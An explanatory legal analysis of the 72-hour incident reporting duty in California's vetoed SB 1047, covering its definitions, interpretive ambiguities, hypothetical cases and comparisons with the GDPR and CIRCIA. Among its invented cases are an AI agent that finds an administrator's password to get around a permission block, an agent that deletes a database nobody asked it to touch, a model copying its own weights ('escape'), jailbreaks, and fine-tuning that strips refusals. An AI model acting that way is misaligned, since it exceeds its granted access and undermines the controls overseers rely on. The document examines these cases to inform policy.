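# The 72-hour AI safety incident reporting duty in California's SB 1047

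## What was SB 1047, and what place did incident reporting have in it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies that train the largest and most expensive AI models, known as "frontier" models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the Legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so it never took effect. One of its duties was incident reporting. A developer would have had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting its model to the state Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

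### Passage and veto

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Its premise, stated in the legislative findings, was that AI without proper human control might help people create biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, or weapons for cyberattack. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported it. OpenAI's leadership opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported two years later.

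The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 on May 21. The Assembly then amended the bill five times and passed it on August 28; the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 16. The Senate had to vote again on the amended text, and accepted the changes on August 29 by 30 to 9. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions between the introduction and the final text, which reached the Governor on September 9.

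Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of training computation and cost to decide which models it covered. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that a law aimed only at the biggest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would, he wrote, apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. Still, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he allowed that a California-only law might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing.

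In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that the Governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and regretted that the Governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to change the text. Wiener has a point about the opposing criticisms, but they do not strictly contradict each other, because a law based on how a model is used could in principle cover a small dangerous model and exempt trivial uses of a large one. That would have required a different law rather than an amended SB 1047, because the bill's first duties applied to a developer before training began, when nobody yet knew all the uses a model would have.

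Neither Newsom nor Wiener mentioned incident reporting. Newsom said the bill would require safeguards and policies and create a state board to oversee frontier models. Wiener's office singled out testing, guardrails, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. The veto is therefore poor evidence of what Newsom thought about a duty to report. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which named three academic and policy figures, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop "workable guardrails". A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that also included a reporting duty.

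### Models, developers and harms

The reporting duty used the bill's general definitions, which determined much about who would have had to report and on what. These definitions come from the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called model weights, until the model gives useful outputs. The bill defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing equipment can run the model without the company that made it.

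A covered model was one whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetical steps, such as multiplications), where that computation cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The developer estimated the cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If the price fell below that, a company could exceed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, and its model would fall outside the bill.

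A company could also have created a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on additional data. The fine-tuning would have had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. All these figures were to apply until January 1, 2027. After that, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds by regulation, while the dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation. If the agency had adopted no regulation in time, the old computing thresholds would have continued.

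A covered model seldom exists in one copy or one form. Companies run many copies, connect them to tools, tune them for particular jobs and build them into products. The bill's name for these was covered model derivatives, and it took in

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with modifications after training other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools or the removal of safeguards;
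- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

The clause on fine-tuned copies applies only where the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000, which is not a covered model either. This looks like a drafting error, since most fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million. It might have made little difference in practice, because a fine-tuned copy inside a working product would usually also count as a copy combined with other software.

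The developer was the individual, company or other nongovernmental body that performed the initial training of a covered model, either from scratch or through fine-tuning above the thresholds. A hospital or bank that only bought access to a covered model was therefore not its developer and would have had no duty to report, even if the model caused an incident there.

Last comes critical harm, the class of outcomes that the whole bill was meant to prevent. A covered model or a derivative had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be one of these:

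- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducted or for which it gave precise instructions;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it (a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
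- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and the last item on its list of harms was open-ended. Three exclusions narrowed the definition. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, if the covered model was only one part of larger software and had not materially contributed to the harm, or if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled the harm.

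An incident was reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of such a harm, even if the harm itself did not occur. The $500 million figure described the scale of the disaster being risked and was not a damage threshold for reports, so an incident that caused no financial loss could still have qualified.

### The other duties, and what reporting added

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against intruders, be able to shut it down fully and promptly, and write, publish (with redactions) and follow a safety and security protocol. Before releasing or using the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor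 had to check compliance every year, and a senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The bill also protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner from retaliation.

Almost everything on that list concerns what a developer plans, tests or certifies. In an incident report, the developer would instead have told the state about a particular event. The reporting duty took up one sentence of the bill, subdivision (g) of the section on developers' duties. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and bills, still lists 72-hour reporting among the main requirements in its two-sentence summary, and there is a good case for treating it as one.

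Suppose a developer published its protocol in January, released its model in March and filed its first statement of compliance in April, within the 30 days the bill allowed. Thieves then copied the weights in May. Without subdivision (g), the Attorney General might not have found out, because the protocol and the statement were both written before the theft.

The next statement of compliance would have been due roughly a year after the first. It would have had to assess the harms the model might cause, assess the risk that the protocol was insufficient, and describe how the signing officer had verified compliance. It would not have had to list past incidents, so a developer could have completed it without describing the theft. The auditor's report was also annual and covered compliance. A company can comply with every security requirement and still lose its weights to a capable enough thief,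 in which case the auditor might have had no violation to record.

The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted protocol or audit report at any time, but officials would need a reason to ask, and neither document would necessarily describe the theft. The bill also let employees go to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was out of compliance or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This channel could have worked within days, but only if an employee knew what had happened, judged it serious and was willing to report it. Subdivision (g) required the company itself to report.

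The reporting duty also applied when some of the other duties did not. The annual statement was due only while a model, or a derivative under the developer's control, was in commercial or public use or available for such use. The pre-release assessment did not apply to a model the company used solely for training and reasonable evaluation. Subdivision (g), which set out the reporting duty, had no such condition. On its wording, a developer had to report an incident affecting a finished covered model still in internal testing, just as it would for a product with millions of users.

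Newsom's objection about size applies to the reporting duty. The definition of a covered model excluded small, specialised models, so their developers would not have had to report even a grave incident, and the Attorney General might have been too reassured by receiving no reports. Newsom's objection about burdens on "the most basic functions" has much less force here, because a developer whose model drafted emails without incident would have had nothing to report. Reports of actual incidents are an obvious source of the empirical evidence Newsom wanted, although neither he nor Wiener made that argument in his statement on the veto.

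The state might have received only some of this evidence, because the duty applied only to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways: autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the loss or misuse of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use of a model to cause critical harm.

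## What counted as an AI safety incident?

SB 1047 defined an AI safety incident in one sentence, section 22602(c). In the text that the California Legislature passed, an incident qualified if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring by means of" any of four things:

- a covered model, or a derivative of one, "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
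- the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights of a model or derivative;
- the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls on people's ability to modify the model or derivative;
- "unauthorized use" of a model or derivative to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The bill defined "model weight" and "critical harm", but not "incident", "demonstrably", "autonomously", "user", "critical failure" or "unauthorized". *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, restated the list without explaining those words. Because the bill was vetoed, no court ever had to interpret them. Their meaning has to come from the rest of the bill and from the rules that California courts use to read statutes.

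### A demonstrable increase in risk

An incident did not have to cause harm to count, so a theft of model weights could have counted even if the thief never ran the model. A year later, SB 53 limited some of its categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The added risk had to be demonstrable, which can mean either plain or provable, and a hunch would not be enough on either meaning. But the bill set no minimum size for the increase. Read literally, it covered an incident that the developer could show had doubled the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from one in ten million to two in ten million. An incident that raised the chance to one in a thousand would not have counted if the increase could not be shown. Nobody can measure such probabilities in practice, so a developer would have had to argue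 from facts such as what the model could do, who now had access to it and which safeguards no longer worked.

Deciding whether an incident increased the risk of critical harm also requires a baseline. The bill provided a rough one by requiring developers to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable" of such harm. A developer that had found its model capable could hardly claim that the model's theft added no risk, though a developer that had found otherwise had a reasonable argument for not reporting the theft. A model still in internal testing might not have been assessed, so the developer would have had to work out its capabilities after the incident, before the 72-hour deadline.

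The risk also had to be of a critical harm, not just any serious harm. An AI system that exposed a million patients' medical records would have done serious damage without, on those facts alone, making a critical harm more likely. Harms excluded from the definition of critical harm did not count here either. One exclusion concerned the role of the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, explains that judges applying this exclusion would often ask a "but-for" question, meaning whether the wrongdoer could have caused the harm anyway. Because the exclusion mentions storage, a developer could not have argued that harm from stolen weights was purely the thief's doing, at least where the thief had no other way to get an equally capable model.

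The definition in section 22602(c) did not require the developer to be at fault. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047* that an incident also had to result from the developer's failure to take reasonable care. Under that condition, a company that suffered a theft despite excellent security would not have had to report it, and a company that did report an incident would have come close to admitting negligence.

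### The four listed means

The first item on the list covers a model that autonomously does something nobody asked for. Such behaviour matters most with AI agents, which are models that people connect to tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. The bill described artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but it did not specify how much autonomy made behaviour autonomous. The June draft also used "autonomously" in its definition of critical harm, but the drafters later replaced the word there with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A lawyer could argue that they changed one passage and kept the other because they meant two different things. On this argument, the first item would cover an agent that acts on its own initiative even while its operator watches every step. Or the drafters may simply have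 overlooked the wording of the first item.

"At the request of a user" is even harder to interpret, because people usually give agents a goal and let them choose the steps. If a user asks an agent to get a website running again and the agent deletes an old database to free up space, it is unclear whether the user requested the deletion. It served the user's goal, but the user never mentioned it and might be horrified. During training, a program may set the tasks and score the results without any user, so nothing the model does is at a user's request. It is also unclear whether an action counts as requested by a user when one agent instructs another. The first item is therefore extremely broad on its own, and only the condition about critical harm excludes everyday mistakes.

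The second item concerns the model's weights. Theft and misappropriation together cover outsiders who break in and employees who take weights entrusted to them. Inadvertent release would include an engineer uploading the weights to a public server by mistake. Unauthorised access includes an intruder reaching the weights, even if there is no sign that they copied anything. "Escape" presumably refers to a model that, while working as an agent, copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control, which would also be autonomous behaviour under the first item.

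Openly releasing a model's weights was not in itself an incident, because a developer that publishes them on purpose does not release them inadvertently. The second item also did not cover a company's other secrets, such as its training code or its private notes on how to get around a model's safeguards. A person who logs in to a chatbot with a stolen password uses the model without reaching its weights, so the fourth item is the most likely to cover that case.

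The third item, critical failure of controls, is the least definite. Technical controls would include filters that block dangerous answers, software that restricts access to the weights, and monitoring of what users do. An administrative control might be a rule that two people must approve any change to a model. "Critical" could describe a total breakdown, or the breakdown of a control that much else depends on. It could also mean a breakdown that bears on critical harm, but then the word would add nothing to the opening condition. A filter that stops working for a night has probably failed critically, but one that misses one dangerous request in ten thousand has not, under any of these meanings, if the developer expected that rate and built other safeguards around it.

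The third item lists only technical and administrative controls, although the bill elsewhere required "administrative, technical, and physical" protections against intruders. A court might infer that a purely physical failure, such as a hole in a fence, did not count. This gap would seldom have mattered, because an electronic door lock is a technical control, and the second item would have applied if an intruder went through the fence and took the weights. Most thefts of weights would have fallen under both items, because thieves have usually defeated a control to get in.

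The fourth item is unauthorised use "to cause or materially enable critical harm". The bill did not specify whose authorisation counted. The most natural reading is the developer's, given through its terms of use and safety protocol. On that reading, a developer with strict terms would have had more unauthorised uses to report than one whose licence allowed everything, which is a strange result for a safety law. It is also unclear whether the harm had to occur. "Use to cause" most naturally includes an attempt, and a definition based on risk would make little sense if developers had to report only after the harm was done. The model's part had to be substantial, however. Mowshowitz took "materially enable" to mean a significant contribution that made a real difference to the outcome.

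The list did not include an actual catastrophe. For example, a customer with a valid account, working within the terms of use, might have followed a model's advice on growing a virus and accidentally started a deadly outbreak. The developer could have argued that none of the four items applied because the model did what its user requested, the weights were safe and the controls worked as designed. New York's legislature addressed such cases in the RAISE Act by adding a "known incidence of critical harm" to a similar list, as the law firm Hunton notes in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

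### Two readings of "by means of"

The largest ambiguity is in the phrase "by means of", which joins the list to the opening condition. If it modifies "increases", the list gives the events that count as incidents, such as a theft of weights that raises the risk (the event reading). If it modifies "occurring", the list gives the routes by which a critical harm would come about (the route reading). An incident could then qualify by making a theft of weights more likely, even if none had happened yet.

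The readings often give the same answer, because a theft of weights that has already happened is a listed event and also raises the risk of critical harm by a listed route. They give different answers when something makes a listed event more likely but the event has not yet happened. Suppose burglars break into an outside firm that designed the security of a developer's data centre and steal the plans. Every lock and alarm at the data centre still works, and nobody has gone near the weights. On the event reading, this is not an AI safety incident, because no weights have been stolen and none of the model's controls has failed. On the route reading, it may well be one, because the burglary raises the risk of a critical harm by means of the theft of weights. Even then, the developer could have argued that it did not have to report the burglary because it was not yet an incident "affecting"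 the model, as the reporting duty required.

Lawyers and commentators at the time disagreed about what the phrase meant, or did not notice it. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, described incidents in one paragraph as "specific events that increase the risk of critical harms", which fits the event reading better. The next paragraph used the route reading, describing them as incidents that increase the risk that critical harms "will occur by means of the following". Mowshowitz read the list as a list of events, writing that an incident meant "one of these happened".

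The grammar favours the route reading. Under the usual rule, known as the last antecedent rule, a qualifying phrase applies to the words immediately before it. Chief Justice Bird set out this rule for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), a case about a deputy sheriff who had lost his rank and a 5 percent pay allowance. The statute's list of punitive actions ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment", and the court held that "for purposes of punishment" limited only "transfer", not the whole list. The court also noted that there was no comma before the phrase, which would have been evidence that it applied to the earlier items too. In SB 1047, "by means of" comes directly after "a critical harm occurring", also without a comma, so the rule ties it to the way the harm occurs.

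Bird discussed two exceptions to the rule. A phrase governs all the earlier words if it applies equally well to each of them, or if it must reach further back for the act as a whole to make sense. She tied the second exception to the broader principle that courts should prefer the reading that best serves the legislature's purpose. The rule also does not always settle the meaning. When the same court interpreted an insurance policy in *Yahoo Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA* (Jenkins, 2022), it found that the rule did not resolve the ambiguity, as quoted in a case note by the law firm Lewis Brisbois. Michael Raphael, a justice of the California Court of Appeal, explains in *Ambiguity Times Three* that when a statute's words allow several reasonable meanings, courts look beyond them to matters such as the statute's history and purpose.

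The best argument for the event reading is the list itself. Accidental release and unauthorised access to a file are things that happen to a developer and make a later killing more likely, as one would expect of incidents, but neither is a means of killing people in any ordinary sense. Autonomous behaviour and unauthorised use can cause harm directly, so they fit either reading.

Bird also repeated the principle that courts avoid interpretations that leave some words without effect, but that principle does not settle which reading is correct here. On the route reading, the fourth item refers to a critical harm that occurs by means of a use to cause critical harm, which is circular. On the event reading, someone uses a model to cause critical harm and so increases the risk of critical harm, which is hardly better.

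The bill's purpose partly supports both readings. A state that wants early warning would want to hear about the stolen plans, which favors the route reading. But the bill dealt with general dangers through protocols, assessments and annual statements, and kept the three-day deadline for incidents. Under the route reading, a developer might also have had to report a rival's layoffs if the dismissed staff included people who knew how to break into the developer's servers. The event reading therefore seems slightly better overall. New York's drafters removed the doubt when they borrowed the list in 2025. The bill text on the New York State Senate's site has "an incident of the following kinds" in place of "by means of". Under California's original wording, a cautious developer would probably have reported some cases that only the route reading covered.

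### Five hypothetical cases

All five of these cases are invented. In each, a company has trained a covered model and has to decide whether section 22602(c) applies.

An engineer who works with the weights every day copies them to a private drive and resigns. The company had authorised his access but not the copying, so this is at least misappropriation, and it falls under the second item on both readings. To count as an incident, the copying must also have demonstrably increased the risk. If the company's own assessment found that the model could materially help someone build a biological weapon once its safeguards were gone, the copying meets that test, because the engineer can now remove the safeguards and the company cannot shut down his copy. The company should report it even if he returned the drive unused a day later, since the bill had no exception for dangers that had passed. If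 tests had shown that the model was incapable of such help, the copying would still be a crime and a commercial loss for the company, but perhaps not an AI safety incident.

In the next case, a user asks an agent to correct figures in a spreadsheet, and the agent also renames forty folders. The first item applies because nobody requested the renaming, but the risk of a critical harm has not increased, so there is nothing to report. In a variant of this case, the agent lacks permission to edit the spreadsheet, so it searches the computer, finds an administrator's password in a text file and uses it to correct the figures. The effect is just as trivial, but the episode is evidence that the model will bypass restrictions that block its task. It is doubtful that the episode increased any risk, because the model already had this tendency and the company has only now learned of it. Read literally,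 SB 1047's definition excludes an incident that only reveals a danger, however alarming the danger is. New York's wording, an incident that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", comes closer to covering the agent with the password.

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose a user uses one to get a description of how nerve agents affect the body, similar to an encyclopaedia entry. Under the bill's exclusion for information available elsewhere, this answer does not add to the risk of a critical harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the exclusion as a limit to "marginal risks", meaning the danger a model adds beyond what a search engine already provides.

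The exclusion replaced a broader one that covered any harm about as easy to cause without the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that the broader wording might exempt a robot that stabbed people, since its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee's replacement covered only information, and the committee admitted that it was imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI. The final text partly addressed this problem by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model. It is unclear whether a web page that reproduces a covered model's answer would count as such a source.

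Even if a jailbreak produced only a harmless answer, a technical control may have failed critically if the same wording also unlocks answers that no ordinary person could find. To decide whether to report, the company would have to try the jailbreak on more dangerous questions, because that one conversation would not show what else it unlocks.

Open release is the most awkward case. The company publishes its weights, and within a week a stranger spends $300 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals, then posts the altered copy online. The company released the weights deliberately, so there was no inadvertent release or unauthorised access. The third item fits better. The refusals were a technical control, the stranger has defeated them completely, and the bill classed the removal of safeguards as a way of modifying a model. If the model is capable enough, the risk of a critical harm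 has increased, so this could well be an AI safety incident.

Even so, the company would probably not have had to report an incident involving a downloaded copy of its model. The duty covered incidents affecting the covered model or derivatives "controlled by the developer", and a developer does not control copies that other people have downloaded. The section-by-section summary treats such copies the same way when discussing the duty to shut models down. The state's lawyers could have argued that the covered model is the set of weights wherever they are, so an attack on one copy affects the model itself. That argument is weak because the bill classed even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit to controlled derivatives would mean very little. The reporting duty therefore would not have covered many of the most likely misuses of openly released models, although developers would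 still have had to consider those misuses before releasing the weights.

In the last example, an engineer discovers that the system that scans users' conversations for signs of weapons work has been off since a routine software update a month ago. This is a complete failure of a technical control, so it satisfies the third item on most meanings of "critical". Whether the risk demonstrably increased depends on the company's other safeguards. If its safety protocol relied on monitoring to catch people the filters missed, nobody would have caught them during that month, and the company can show this from its own documents without finding anyone who misused the model. If monitoring only backed up several stronger safeguards, the increase was small, though the bill set no minimum.

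If the company had kept the month's conversations, it could have reviewed them and, if it found no misuse, argued that the risk of critical harm had not increased. A company that had deleted them could not have proved whether the risk had increased. Under a test of demonstrable risk, that company might have felt freer not to report, although its failure was worse.

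## When did the 72 hours start, and what did a developer have to send?

Under the final text of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed, section 22603(g) gave a developer 72 hours to notify the Attorney General of an AI safety incident. The 72 hours started when the developer learned of the incident, or learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The bill made no allowance for nights, weekends or holidays. Several of its other duties required only "reasonable care", and section 22606 listed what a court should weigh in judging that care, but trying hard did not excuse a developer that missed the reporting deadline.

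### Knowledge and reasonable belief

A company that knows of an incident almost always has facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe it had happened, and it usually had those facts earlier. The reasonable-belief trigger would therefore have set the deadline in nearly every case. Short accounts of the bill tended to omit this. Inside Global Tech, for example, first gave the deadline as 72 hours "after discovery", which could suggest that a company had time to finish its investigation before the 72 hours began. It described both triggers only further down.

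The sentence does not specify which deadline applies when the two differ. Courts would probably have rejected an argument that "or" let the developer pick the later one, because no developer would ever pick the earlier deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger would then have no effect. The act also directed courts to read it liberally to achieve its purposes.

The test depended on the facts the developer had learned, regardless of how anyone at the company interpreted them. Suppose an engineer had logs showing that an outsider had copied the weights, but her manager preferred to blame a faulty sensor. The 72 hours would still have started if a reasonable person with the same logs would have believed that the weights had been stolen. An honest mistake about the law would not have stopped the 72 hours from running either.

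The facts had to support a belief that the event met every part of the definition of an AI safety incident, including the increased risk of a critical harm. A company that had not yet assessed its model might therefore have known about a theft for days before the 72 hours started, so its deadline would have been later for the models it understood least.

"Learning" also seems to require that somebody actually found out. The 72 hours would not have started when a developer *should* have known, so an unread alert would not have started them. A company with careless monitoring could have had later deadlines than an attentive one, although it might have broken the separate duty to have reasonable cybersecurity protections.

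The bill also did not specify whether the company's knowledge meant that of a night-shift analyst, the head of security or the chief executive. Courts commonly attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the analyst's knowledge would probably have been enough to start the 72 hours. A company that gave its analysts no quick way to reach its lawyers could have lost much of that time before anyone started on the report.

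### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company has released a covered model, and its assessment found that the model could materially help someone who removed its safeguards build a biological weapon.

| Time | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 11:40 p.m. | Monitoring software flags a very large transfer from a server that holds the weights. Nobody reads the alert. | None |
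| Saturday, 8:15 a.m. | An engineer reads the alert and assumes that it was a scheduled backup. | None |
| Saturday, 10:30 a.m. | The backup team tells her that it ran no backup that night. | Probably none yet |
| Saturday, 2:20 p.m. | Access logs show that a colleague's account sent the weight files to an unknown outside address. The colleague was on a flight and had not logged in. | The 72 hours start |
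| Monday, 9:00 a.m. | An outside forensic firm begins work. | None |
| Tuesday, 2:20 p.m. | The forensic firm is still working. | The report is due |
| Thursday, 4:45 p.m. | The firm confirms that intruders have a complete, working copy. | None; the report is already two days late if the company has waited |

If the 72 hours had started only when the company was certain of the theft, the report would have been due at 4:45 p.m. on the second Sunday, more than eight days after the transfer and five days after the actual deadline. The company would also have had some control over that date, since it hires the forensic firm and decides how much proof to ask for. The reasonable-belief trigger removed that control, because by Saturday afternoon the logs and the colleague's flight were strong evidence of a theft.

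The Attorney General could have argued that the 72 hours started at 10:30 a.m., when the company had detected an unexplained transfer from a server that held dangerous weights. The company could have answered that staff move large files for many reasons. The two times are less than four hours apart, and a cautious company would count from the earlier one. The starting time would matter more if the engineer had waited until Monday to check the access logs. Subdivision (g) did not require a developer to investigate a suspicion quickly, so a two-day wait could have delayed the deadline by two days.

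Suppose the forensic firm finds on Thursday that the files belonged to an old, small model that had been mislabelled. Saturday's belief was reasonable but wrong. Read literally, the bill required a report of each AI safety incident, and the reasonable-belief trigger only set the deadline. If there was no incident, a company that hadn't reported had broken no rule. A company could therefore have waited in the hope that the alarm was false, but its report would have been late if the incident was real. The safer course was to report on Tuesday and correct the report on Thursday.

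### Earlier 72-hour rules

Other laws already used a 72-hour limit, but they count it from a different point. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to tell a regulator about breaches of personal data. Article 33, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, sets the limit at 72 hours "after having become aware of it". The limit applies only "where feasible", and an organisation that takes longer must give its reasons. Organisations need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.

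*Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, takes awareness to mean "sufficient certainty" that the breach affects personal data. If the stolen files had contained personal data, the company and the regulator might have argued about whether Saturday's logs provided that certainty. SB 1047 required only a reasonable belief, so the logs would more clearly have been enough. The GDPR also requires notice "without undue delay", so the commentary treats 72 hours as an outer limit, and an organisation that can report sooner must do so. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a developer could have had its report ready on the first evening and sent it on the third day.

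The European Commission has proposed extending the European deadline to 96 hours and focusing on higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU, made up of member states' governments, agreed a position on October 21, 2026 that includes both changes, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the Parliament cannot start until its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

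The closest American parallel is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under it, organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance are to report cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives an organisation 72 hours after it "reasonably believes that the covered cyber incident has occurred", and forbids CISA to require a report sooner.

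CIRCIA's wording is very close to SB 1047's, but an organisation believes something only when someone there has formed the belief. A company whose staff had all unreasonably dismissed the evidence could argue that CIRCIA's clock had not started. A developer could not have made that argument under SB 1047, because learning facts that supported a reasonable belief was enough to start the clock.

CIRCIA's reporting duties are not yet in force. They take effect on dates that CISA must set in a final rule, which the statute required within 18 months of the proposed rule. CISA published the proposed rule in April 2024, so the final rule was due around October 2025. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still pending on November 11. Companies had complained about the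 rule's scope, cost and overlap with other federal reporting duties. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gave early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial companies, 23 NYCRR Part 500, counts the 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. This wording leaves more room for delay than any of the others because the company must first reach a conclusion, although the regulation also requires notice as promptly as possible. On the facts of the worked example, a financial company might have claimed that it didn't determine that an incident had occurred until Thursday.

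SB 1047 cites none of these laws, and the shared 72-hour figure is weak evidence that its drafters borrowed from one of them. The drafters may simply have thought three days was about right.

### What the report had to contain

The bill required a developer to "report" an incident but did not prescribe a form or list what the report had to contain. In the worked example, the developer could apparently have complied by sending a two-line email on Tuesday that named the model and said someone had probably stolen its weights.

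The drafters were much more exact about other documents. They listed nine things that a safety and security protocol had to do, four that an audit report had to include and three that an annual statement of compliance had to cover. The GDPR requires at least a description of the nature of the breach, with approximate numbers where possible, as Advisera's *notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* sets out. CIRCIA's list is longer. So far as the information is available, a report must describe

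- the affected systems, the likely dates and the effect on operations;
- the weaknesses that the attackers exploited, their methods and the defences in place;
- anything that helps to identify the attackers;
- the kinds of information that they reached;
- a person whom CISA can contact.

After an AI incident, the Attorney General would also have wanted to know what the model could do and whether the company could still shut down every copy. SB 1047 did not require the developer to report either. Officials could have demanded the unredacted protocol and audit report, but the bill gave them no similar right to more detail about an incident. They would have had to rely on the company's goodwill or on powers outside the bill to get it.

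The lack of a follow-up requirement was probably a worse gap. A deadline that starts before a company is certain will produce first reports that are incomplete and sometimes wrong. On Tuesday the company in the example does not know how the intruders got in or whether their copy works. It learns both on Thursday, but the bill did not require it to report either. The U.S. Code requires prompt updates whenever substantial new information appears, until the organisation tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident, and the organisation must also preserve the relevant data. The word "each" in subdivision (g) would have helped a little, because if the thieves later used the weights in an attack, that could have been a new incident with a new deadline.

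The bill also had no shorter deadline for emergencies. Developers had the same three days to report a theft that might matter next year as they had to report a model that was attacking a water system that afternoon. Subdivision (g) allowed them to wait even in the second case, though no sensible company would. SB 53 later added a shorter deadline for imminent danger.

State officials could not easily have filled these gaps by regulation. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to make rules on computing thresholds and audits, and to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, but neither provision mentioned incident reports. Developers had to "consider" guidance from that agency and from federal standards bodies, so a voluntary standard form might have developed.

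One advantage of leaving so much out was that subdivision (g) needed no further rule before it could operate. It would have taken effect with the rest of the act, normally on January 1, 2025 for a bill signed the previous September. CIRCIA left the contents and form of reports, and much of the definition, to a federal agency, and more than four years later it still does not require anyone to report. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) draws a different lesson from that delay in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Commenting on a proposal by OpenAI for a federal AI law, Khan argues that the hard part of such a duty is defining the event that triggers it, and that the duty also needs a clock, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. SB 1047 had a clock, a named recipient and a vague definition, but almost nothing on confidentiality.

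### What the Attorney General could do with a report

The Attorney General, California's chief law officer, would have both received the reports and sued developers. Earlier drafts would have sent the reports to a proposed Frontier Model Division instead. The final bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for experts in AI safety, in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It did not entitle the board to see incident reports.

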